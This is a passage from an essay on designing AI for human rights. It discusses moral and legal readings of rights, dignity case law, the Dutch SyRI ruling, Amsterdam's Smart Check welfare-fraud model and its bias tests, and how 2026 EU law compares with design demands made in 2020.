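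Tasioulas, following the economist Amartya Sen, disagrees. He argues that people can take a right seriously without wanting a law about it, and that a law would sometimes do harm. This affects how one judges the 2020 proposal. Designers who use only the moral reading have left the job unfinished if Habermas is right, but on Sen and Tasioulas's view they have chosen one of several legitimate ways to honour a right and need to show only that it works.

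The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disputed the contrast between moral and legal interpretation. He argued that judges already interpret rights morally, whether or not they admit it, and that they are right to do so. When a constitution guarantees "equal protection", it states an abstract moral principle, and judges have to do moral philosophy to work out what that principle requires. Their reading must still fit the text and past decisions.

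George Letsas has applied this approach to the European Convention, which the Strasbourg court calls a "living instrument". The phrase comes from *Tyrer*, a 1978 case about a 15-year-old boy whom an Isle of Man court had sentenced to three strokes of the birch. The Strasbourg judges held that the punishment was degrading, even though the island's government argued that local opinion supported it. Letsas reads such judgments as attempts to work out what a right really demands, rather than what its drafters or the local majority thought. Besson, in *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, also finds that the reasoning of human rights courts has all the features of moral reasoning. The critical review of Buchanan ends by calling legality and morality "two hearts beating as one".

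If this is even partly right, Aizenberg and van den Hoven misdescribe what they leave out, because case law is then a large body of moral interpretation by judges who had to hear both sides and give reasons. For example, the Court of Justice ruled that screening software must take account of facts that point to a passenger's innocence as well as guilt. This is a legal requirement, but it is also good ethics, and a design team could adopt it for a fraud detector whether or not the law requires it.

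Dworkin's theory works best for short, abstract articles such as "Human dignity is inviolable". It works badly for Article 27, which makes workers' consultation depend on other laws. A judge who believes that workers have a moral right to consultation still can't enforce one against a private employer, while a design team with the same belief can consult the workers. The moral and legal readings give different answers here because the article's wording binds the judge, even though the judge and the team may agree entirely about what employers owe their staff.

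Many lawyers also reject Dworkin's view of what judges *ought* to do, objecting that unelected judges shouldn't impose their moral opinions on an elected parliament. This objection applies at least as strongly to designers, who aren't elected either.

### A laser game in Bonn

Dignity is the best test of how moral and legal interpretation differ, because it is the most openly moral word in the Charter and the root of Aizenberg and van den Hoven's tree. The leading EU case on dignity, *Omega*, concerned a game, and Trüe sets the judgment as an exercise for students in *Introduction to EU Law*.

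In August 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn despite opposition from some residents. Customers fired laser devices styled like sub-machine guns at electronic tags. Omega had assured the Bonn police authority that players would aim only at fixed tags in the corridors, but the authority noticed that players also wore tags on their jackets. In September it prohibited games that involved "playing at killing" people, with a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played.

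Omega appealed as far as Germany's Federal Administrative Court, which considered the game an affront to dignity under the German constitution. The judges objected that pretending to kill people for fun could awaken or strengthen in players an attitude that denies others' right to respect, though they accepted that nobody was degrading an opponent. The players' consent made no difference, because nobody could waive such a basic principle for entertainment.

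The case reached the Court of Justice because Omega's later equipment came from a British company, Pulsar, which marketed the same game lawfully in the United Kingdom. The ban therefore restricted trade in services between member states. The German judges asked whether a state could justify such a restriction with its own idea of dignity, or only with one that all member states shared.

On 14 October 2004 the Court ruled for Bonn. It held that EU law also protects dignity as a general principle, that a state may protect it in a way that other states do not, and that the ban was proportionate. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), the order covered only the version with human targets, so Omega could still let people shoot at the walls. The Court's Advocate General had earlier reached the same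 result and, according to a European Court of Justice summary of her opinion, thought a milder measure was probably impossible.

In *Omega*, the Court let Germany decide for itself whether laser games violate dignity, without defining dignity or answering the question. Under EU law, the same game could be considered harmless in London and an affront to dignity in Bonn. The judgment therefore gives designers no European standard of dignity, only permission for national ones, which is a practical problem for a company that wants to sell one product in every member state.

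A design team planning the same game would have had to answer the question the Court left open. Halbertal's three kinds of violation, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven use, don't help much, because willing players neither humiliate each other nor make anyone superfluous. If the team had tested a prototype, players would probably have loved it. The neighbours would have objected, but the team could easily have treated their objection as a matter of taste.

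The German judges' reasoning is more useful to a designer than the European ruling. They reasoned that a product can offend against dignity through the attitude it trains in its users, even if it has no victim. Anyone designing a chatbot that plays a human character for users to abuse could ask whether it does this. The reasoning is also grounds for not relying too much on consent. If people can't waive their dignity, a product could still violate it even if every workshop participant was happy with the design. The obvious objection is that the judges made a psychological claim, and researchers could test whether laser games make people less respectful. A design team could run that study before launch.

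### What courts do with the word "dignity"

*Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (McCrudden, 2008) surveys how courts in many countries use dignity. It finds a small core on which everyone seems to agree: every human being has intrinsic worth, other people should respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of the individual. Beyond this core, it finds no common conception of dignity. Courts disagree about what the worth consists in, which kinds of treatment violate it, and what it requires the state to do.

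He traces part of the problem to the drafting of the Universal Declaration. The philosopher Jacques Maritain advised that countries with opposed beliefs could agree to ban torture if they didn't try to agree on why it was wrong. The word "dignity" took the place of a shared theory, and each country could supply its own. This worked very well for diplomats, but judges later had to decide cases using the same word.

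Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed how it applied dignity to abortion between 1975 and 1993, although the constitution's words on dignity stayed the same. In 1975 the court struck down a law that had relaxed restrictions on abortion. It connected dignity with the life of the foetus, which therefore outweighed the woman's freedom. In 1993 it described the woman's rights in terms of dignity as well, and the balance between the two became noticeably more even.

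McCrudden concludes that dignity mainly helps judges with problems specific to judging. It lets them signal that one interest outweighs another when the two have no common measure. It lets them adapt a universal right to local history, as South African judges did when they took account of apartheid in refusing to evict squatters. It also lets them derive new rights. Israel's parliament deliberately left equality out of a basic law on human dignity because the parties couldn't agree on it, and Israel's Supreme Court then derived equality from dignity. Some readers will think this hides choices that judges ought to defend openly. McCrudden says he is explaining the practice, not justifying it.

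He also acknowledges that his evidence is limited. It comes from a small range of countries whose constitutions have different wording, and many of the cases are hard ones, where disagreement is normal. Judges may agree much more about easy cases that people don't take to court. He reports that the scholar Paolo Carozza reads the same developments more hopefully, as courts gradually working out what dignity means in practice.

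McCrudden's survey weakens Habermas's account but doesn't refute it. If dignity is how morality enters the law, rather different moralities seem to be entering in different countries. Habermas could answer that the word is more useful for flagging serious wrongs than as a definition. The core meaning that McCrudden found is enough to condemn slavery or torture, but not enough for an engineer to decide whether an AI may conduct a job interview.

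For designers, the survey is mainly a warning about their own documents. In a dispute about a design, both sides can usually appeal to dignity. A company could say that automated hiring respects dignity because it spares applicants a prejudiced interviewer, and a union could say that it violates dignity because no person listens. If the team then writes that it chose "the option that best respects dignity", it has done what McCrudden's critics accuse judges of doing. It would be more honest to write that the team considered freedom from prejudice more important than being heard by a person, and to explain why. The team should also note that the third part of the core, which concerns the state, gives little guidance to a private firm.

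### When nobody has the last word

Judges use moral reasoning more than Aizenberg and van den Hoven's sentence suggests, and designers can draw on court judgments. Legal interpretation still differs from moral interpretation, mostly in that a court's interpretation has legal authority, can settle a dispute and can lead to a remedy.

The standard objection to a moral reading without an authority is that it leaves disagreements unresolved. According to Tasioulas, law can select one interpretation so that people who disagree still know what to expect from each other. It can also draw a line where morality permits several, such as between free speech and hate speech. For example, two care homes might both design for dignity, think carefully and consult their residents, but reach different conclusions. One decides that a robot should wash residents because many people find it embarrassing to be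 washed by a stranger, and the other decides that only a person should. A new resident who objects to either home's decision has no authority to appeal to.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven would send disputes over what a right morally requires to a public body. If such a body existed, it would have to give reasons, treat similar cases alike and enforce its decisions, and designers would soon be studying them. It would be a kind of court, and its decisions would be a kind of case law. Giving the moral interpretation an authority to settle disputes would therefore make it much more like the legal one.

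Courts don't settle moral disagreement, as the two German abortion decisions show. But they do end the legal dispute, and people who think the judges were wrong still have to comply. Buchanan writes that law takes the most fundamental moral issues off the table "at least provisionally", which is usually enough for an engineer with a release date.

Design teams also decide what rights require, though no one has authorised them to. Once a company has sold its interviewing software to a thousand employers, its view of what applicants deserve is final for most of the people who apply. Buchanan argues that international human rights law needs a moral justification because people wield power through it, and the same is true of software. It therefore matters who takes part. Access Now criticised the Commission for giving most of the Expert Group's seats to business representatives and only a handful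 to people from civil society. If no official body has authority over the moral interpretation of a right, the people who can afford to attend the meetings will probably gain that authority.

The difference that matters most to the person whose right is at stake is remedy. A design team that discovers a breach improves the next version, which helps future applicants but not those the old version rejected. A court can award a remedy to the people already rejected. Designers could partly copy this by requiring the company to keep a record of everyone a faulty version scored, tell them about the fault and reassess them. The design method allows this, but if the company refuses, the applicants will need a law to make it comply.

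## A court judgment and a design project on welfare fraud

Two Dutch attempts to find welfare fraud by computer failed for different reasons. The national government's system, SyRI, lost its legal basis in February 2020, when the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The city of Amsterdam built its own system, Smart Check, with bias tests and consultations. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it later that year.

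The SyRI judges applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and Amsterdam followed general guidelines for "responsible AI", so neither case rested on the Charter's four values. Smart Check is therefore evidence about designing for values in general, but it did not test Aizenberg and van den Hoven's method. The SyRI judges did refer to solidarity, but as a reason to fight fraud, because they accepted that fraud damages the solidarity on which the benefits system depends.

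### How SyRI worked, and who could challenge it

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") grew out of earlier projects, including one from 2005 that used water consumption to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and some other public bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to combine their records. The records could cover 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, education and health insurance.

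An agency replaced the names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. A person got points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for less probable indicators. A total above a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. The agency then restored the names and sent these people's data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whom to report as worth investigating. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

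Five organisations and two writers sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The organisations included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights groups, and an association that protects the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. The judges turned away the two writers because they had not shown a concrete connection between their own lives and the data in SyRI, which is hard to show when people receive no information from the system. The National Client Participation Council, a statutory body, had the most direct mandate of the claimants to speak for benefit recipients, but the judges turned it away too because it had no legal personality.

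### Why the court found no fair balance

Article 8, much like the Charter, requires an interference with private life to have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, in this case for the country's economic well-being. The judges accepted much of the government's case. The claimants did not dispute the State's estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. They did object that SyRI projects had achieved nothing, but the judges replied that, under Strasbourg case law, a state can show a pressing need for a measure without first establishing that it works. The judges therefore never examined how much fraud SyRI had found.

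The judges found that the legislation did not fairly balance its benefits against the harm to private life, mainly because the State refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The State argued that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew them. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but gave the judges no way to check this. The judges also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

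The secrecy made the danger of discrimination worse. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for instance with poverty or a migration background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this.

Nobody independent reviewed a project as a whole before it began, either. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The State had assessed the legislation's effects on data protection, but not those of the five projects that followed.

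The Hague District Court interpreted Article 8 of the Convention in light of the data protection principles in the Charter and the GDPR, especially transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for a specified purpose) and data minimisation.

The judges declared the provisions on SyRI to have no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented, but refused to order the State to publish its models or destroy the data. They held that risk profiles are not in themselves contrary to Article 8 of the Convention. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind the GDPR restricts, whether the legislation was clear enough, or whether SyRI violated the Convention's rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They also did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

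A government could read this as advice on how to build a better system, with less data, an open model and an independent check beforehand. Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, before the judgment, and its system met the first two conditions quite well.

### A model built to be fair

MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check together. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), explains why the city was so careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government was using an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and the government resigned in 2021.

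When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Smart Check was close to what the SyRI claimants had suggested when they argued that the government should check applications better instead of investigating people afterwards.

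The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates an applicant's score by adding up separate contributions from their characteristics, so that staff can see what raised it. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postal codes, because these can reveal ethnic origin.

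They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city itself considered the labels open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. More than half of the people in the training data also counted as worth investigating, while the existing process flagged only about 7%.

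The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
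| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who did not need investigating, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

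It could not have equalised every measure at once. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate (for Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%). If the model flags one group more often, the two groups can have the same false positive share only if a larger share of that group's flags are correct. Engineers can calculate these trade-offs but can't use the results alone to decide which kind of equality matters most.

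### Bias that changed direction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

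The team also tested its caseworkers and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. This test may have been the most useful thing the project did, because authorities rarely check the human process before replacing it.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases that had not deserved it, the team did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the bias against men remained and the gap between full-time parents and people without children grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants overall would not guarantee equal results for subgroups such as migrant women.

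In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. The threshold for flagging people was probably too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but it is much harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

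Some of the change may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

An account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, conflicts with the journalists' analysis of how well the model performed. It reports that the official evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and could not determine whether the model discriminated. The journalists' analysis is more detailed and uses figures that the city supplied, but the journalists also note that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two directly. The safest conclusion is that the city had no convincing evidence that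 Smart Check was fairer or better than its caseworkers.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

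The city then went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this was also a decision. A city that introduces a new system should have to show that it is an improvement, so it was reasonable to stop, but that doesn't excuse leaving the old process alone. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

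### What the judges and the designers could see

The judges were able to rule without learning whether SyRI was accurate or biased, because the State had to justify the interference and its secrecy about the system counted against it. Participants in a design workshop have no such power over a company or ministry that refuses to explain its system.

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model, would probably have done much better than SyRI before the same judges. It used 15 characteristics, whereas SyRI used 17 broad categories of data. Amsterdam also knew far more about its model because it had measured the results, and it gave journalists several versions of the code. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, records assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights. The entry also describes a process in which one employee would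 check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

According to the same entry, the model was expected to treat groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the pilot did not confirm this. A system can therefore have many of the safeguards that SyRI lacked and still treat people unequally. A judge in a discrimination case could consider figures like those from the pilot, but only if someone has already run a pilot to produce them.

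The design process also gave people a chance to say that they didn't want the system at all. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After several meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the small number of irregularities, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

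Judges also consider the objection about proportion, but the Participation Council started from different facts. The Hague judges began with the hundreds of millions of euros lost to fraud and concluded that the need was pressing. The council noted that only about 3% of applicants were committing fraud and asked why the city should analyse everyone else's data to find them. Both facts are relevant, but a government that consults only its fraud investigators will mostly hear about the losses.

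### Who decides

The city followed part of the council's advice by removing age and some other variables from the model, then went ahead with the pilot. "Everyone was against it", recalls Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council.

Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role". The recipients changed which data the model used, but they had no say in whether the city tested it on them. The city eventually stopped because of the pilot's results, although these confirmed the council's fear of discrimination. The case therefore only partly supports the common criticism that consultation without power is token, with organisers accepting suggestions that improve their plan and overruling the one that would end it. Consultation can even make things worse if it gives an unwanted system a better reputation.

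Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that their 2020 proposal does not settle who decides who the right stakeholders are, how to tell whether those stakeholders agree, who judges when a team has done enough rounds of investigation, or whether an outside body should certify the process.

Choosing the stakeholders gives the organiser a lot of influence. In January 2024, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that it wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. Under the rules for the Participation Council's successor, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city executive appoints the members and writes the profile for selecting them. It must weigh their advice if they deliver it on time, but need not follow it. Former members of the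 Participation Council can't join, so that other people get a turn. Rotation is a reasonable aim, but this rule also excludes the people with the most experience of questioning an algorithm.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check, so most of the bodies consulted were in favour, but the body that represented the people under investigation was opposed. Whether this was a consensus depends on whose agreement counts. De Koning believes that the opposing body would never have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. People who face checks do have a reason to oppose any check, and taxpayers have interests too, which is a good argument against giving recipients an automatic veto. But Deloitte's approval doesn't answer the recipients' objection, because a consulting firm can't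 accept an intrusion into private life on someone else's behalf.

Advice in the 2020 proposal would have helped here. Aizenberg and van den Hoven tell designers to notice when stakeholders fall silent and to treat this as a reason to step back, but when the Participation Council stopped engaging with the project after six months, the city carried on. They also recommend putting off the obvious technical solution while people explore alternatives. Van der Vliet and other advocates cared more about the cost of living, the paperwork, and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. A team that had begun by asking recipients what they needed might have built that instead. Amsterdam's failure is therefore weaker evidence against Aizenberg and van den Hoven's method than it seems, because the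 city chose the technology first and consulted the recipients afterwards.

Certifying the process wouldn't have solved the problem. Amsterdam had done the assessments, bias tests and consultations, and would probably have earned its certificate before the pilot began. De Zwart complained that the city had used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". A certifier would do better to require results from a live trial and make the team state in advance how much bias would end the project.

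Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that whoever introduces an AI system is responsible for designing it for human rights, while public bodies oversee the work and settle disputes. This makes sense when a private company introduces the system, but in both Dutch cases public authorities had built it themselves. SyRI's steering group was a form of state oversight, but The Hague District Court gave it little weight because its members shared the aim of catching fraud.

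The institution that settles a dispute therefore has to be separate from the one that builds the system and hear the dispute early enough. Amsterdam's elected city council could have settled the dispute over Smart Check with a vote in spring 2022, when the Participation Council had objected and the welfare department wanted to continue. Instead, council members learned about the system in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

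A vote would have made someone answerable to the public for overruling the recipients, but it would not have protected recipients from a majority that wanted tougher checks. They need a court for that, and the SyRI case shows that their own representatives may not be able to sue. The judges noted that Dutch law allows works councils, which represent a company's employees, to bring certain cases. With a similar right, benefit recipients' councils could challenge a system like Smart Check without waiting for a civil rights group to do it.

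## Whether design can go beyond what the law requires

If designers start from values and ask stakeholders what those values entail, the resulting requirements can "go beyond the present scope of the law". Aizenberg and van den Hoven give this as their reason for using the moral reading of rights rather than the legal one. In its 2019 Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group similarly claims that ethical principles may require more than existing legal obligations do.

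The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of that group, had already named the idea "soft ethics" in 2018. Hard ethics, in his terms, is the moral argument people use to make or change laws. Soft ethics concerns what an organisation that already complies with the law ought to do beyond it, without breaking the rules or looking for ways round them. Floridi thinks this works only where the law is already morally sound, as he believes it broadly is in the EU. A developer whose government requires censorship, for example, can't act ethically by complying with the law and then doing more.

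Floridi treats the Charter as part of the legal minimum that soft ethics builds on, while Aizenberg and van den Hoven use it to derive requirements that go beyond the law. A team can use the Charter both ways, but it has to check its product against the law as well as the values, because a product can exceed the law on one point and fall short of it on another. For example, a lender that deletes every application within a day to protect privacy might be unable to give a rejected customer the explanation that the law requires.

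### Four meanings of "beyond"

Design can go beyond the law by covering actors whom the Charter doesn't bind. Only some Charter articles have horizontal effect, meaning that they apply between private parties. Users of a video site may therefore not be able to sue it for limiting their freedom of expression, but the site's designers can still treat that freedom as a requirement. Aizenberg and van den Hoven connect this approach with companies' responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The approach matters mostly for freedom of expression and solidarity rights, since other laws already bind companies on data protection and equality.

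Design can also address harms that no law names. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine a university that replaces its academic counsellors with software that generates a study plan for each student. The plan may fit the student's grades and specialisation, but a counsellor also draws out interests the student wouldn't have mentioned and helps in moments of anxiety. Those conversations are part of what makes a university a community, yet probably no student could sue over losing them. Language models can now hold such conversations too, so the university would have to find out whether students miss talking to a person or just having the conversation.

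Design can also pursue positive aims. Impact assessments mostly identify what a system must not do, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven call "what not". They want designers to ask "what yes" as well, meaning what people need and how a system could provide it. Hans de Zwart, for example, suggested to Amsterdam an algorithm that would find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. A city is unlikely to lose a court case for not building one. Courts do sometimes impose positive duties on states, though, such as the duty to investigate a disappearance, so the difference between design and law is one of degree.

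Finally, designers can act before the law requires them to. Only this meaning, of the four, can be tested against later developments in the law, and more than six years have passed since the 2020 paper.

### The demands of 2020 and the law of 2026

The paper's analysis of the Charter contains five main demands on AI systems. The table compares them with EU law in December 2026.

| Demand in 2020 | Closest EU law now | What remains for designers |
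|---|---|---|
| People can contest decisions | GDPR right to contest solely automated decisions | Many decisions that people make with a system's help; a burden of proof on the operator from the start |
| People get reasons they can understand | GDPR right of access; Article 86 of the AI Act | Reasons that justify the decision, without a request |
| Limits on inferring personality | Bans on inferring emotions at work and on predicting crime solely from profiling | Most personality scores, especially those based on text |
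| No discrimination on unlisted grounds | An open list in Article 21 of the Charter, but closed lists in the directives on employment | Nearly all of it |
| Gradual automation | Duty to consult workers before mass layoffs | The pace itself |

The right to contest a decision was law before the paper appeared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR has, since 2018, given people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. But Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions such gaps as a reason many scholars doubt that a GDPR right to an explanation would be effective. The Court of Justice has narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly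 on it.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven also want the operator to bear the burden of proof from the start. EU discrimination law shifts the burden to an employer only after the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. That is hard to do without seeing other applicants' scores, so a company that gave rejected applicants group-level results would still go well beyond what the law requires.

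### The right to an explanation

The law has changed most on giving reasons for decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice read the GDPR as entitling people to a real explanation of automated decisions about them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (Article 86, reproduced in its current wording in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*).

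Article 86 of the AI Act applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

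It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change its wording. But the Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 113, even the rules for classifying the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before then.

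The bank has an even better argument in the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Apart from its bans, the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before that date only if the system's design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects today has no claim under Article 86, and may have none in 2029 either if the vendor leaves the tool as it is. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts it in August 2030.

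Enforcement is also uneven. Article 86 isn't among the duties for which the Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, so member states have to set the penalty. The exception is for certain companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. If such a company used that system to screen its own job applicants, the EU's AI Office could fine it for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 86.

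Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it remains in the shadow of the GDPR. In lending, Article 86 will also overlap with the new Consumer Credit Directive. From 20 November 2026, the directive's rules will entitle borrowers to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

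BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) is more hopeful. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations to contain enough for people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. These recommendations are for the officials who will write guidelines, but a design team could adopt them all without waiting for the guidelines.

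Even a fully effective Article 86 wouldn't provide the "legible justifications" that the 2020 paper asks for. An explanation might be that two recent changes of address lowered an applicant's credit score, but a justification would have to show why moving house is a good reason to refuse a loan. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using credit scoring as its example, and argues for justifiable AI over merely explainable AI. A team that tested whether its reasons for a decision were fair, as well as clear, would still be going beyond what the law requires.

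How far a design goes beyond the law also depends on the country. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision. If a lender used the same screen to explain its decisions worldwide, it would be doing more than the law requires in India, while the same screen would partly comply with the law in Austria.

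### Emotions and personality

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025, seems to respond directly to the concerns about hiring raised in the 2020 paper. The Act's recitals cite the weak scientific basis of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. FPF's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* examines the ban alongside the Commission's guidelines and finds it narrow in some respects and broad in others.

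The guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and to online workplaces, and they treat an "attitude" as an emotion, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Medical and safety uses are exempt, but stress monitoring for general well-being isn't. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to inferring emotions from written text. FPF considers it unclear whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign.

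The earlier example of a video interview scored for teamwork shows how much the ban leaves out. A tool that infers enthusiasm from an applicant's face is illegal, but the ban doesn't cover one that infers anxiety from the transcript. It probably doesn't cover a teamwork score either, because teamwork is a trait, not an emotion. This gap matters more now that AI interviewers run on language models, which work very well with text. The imbalance of power is the same whether the tool analyses a face or a transcript, so a team that takes the reason for the ban seriously would extend it to transcripts.

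The law has gone further for some workers. The Platform Work Directive bars companies that organise work through an app from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source, so a food courier has more protection from such processing than an office worker. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

The AI Act's ban on predicting crime comes even closer to what Aizenberg and van den Hoven wanted, because they objected to judging people on what an algorithm predicts they will do. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban aims to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour. But it applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it may not cover a police force that also uses one relevant fact about the person.

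Some of this was already law before the AI Act. FPF reports that in 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority used the GDPR to stop Budapest Bank from analysing emotions in recorded calls. Some design choices that seemed to go beyond the law in 2020 were therefore probably already required by it, although nobody had yet brought a case.

### What the law has not reached

EU law has hardly extended protection against discrimination to unlisted grounds. Article 21 of the Charter has an open list, but the EU employment directives name particular grounds, such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. In *Kaltoft*, a 2014 case about a Danish childminder who said he had lost his job because of his weight, the Court of Justice refused to add obesity to those grounds, though it accepted that obesity can sometimes amount to a disability. Job applicants treated worse because they pause before answering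 would be even less likely to win protection. Designers can go furthest beyond the law here, but they have little guidance on which differences in treatment are unfair, less than in any other area.

No EU law sets how fast a company may automate. An employer planning mass layoffs has to consult workers' representatives, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after it notifies the authorities. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagined a much more gradual schedule for bus companies, with time to retrain the drivers.

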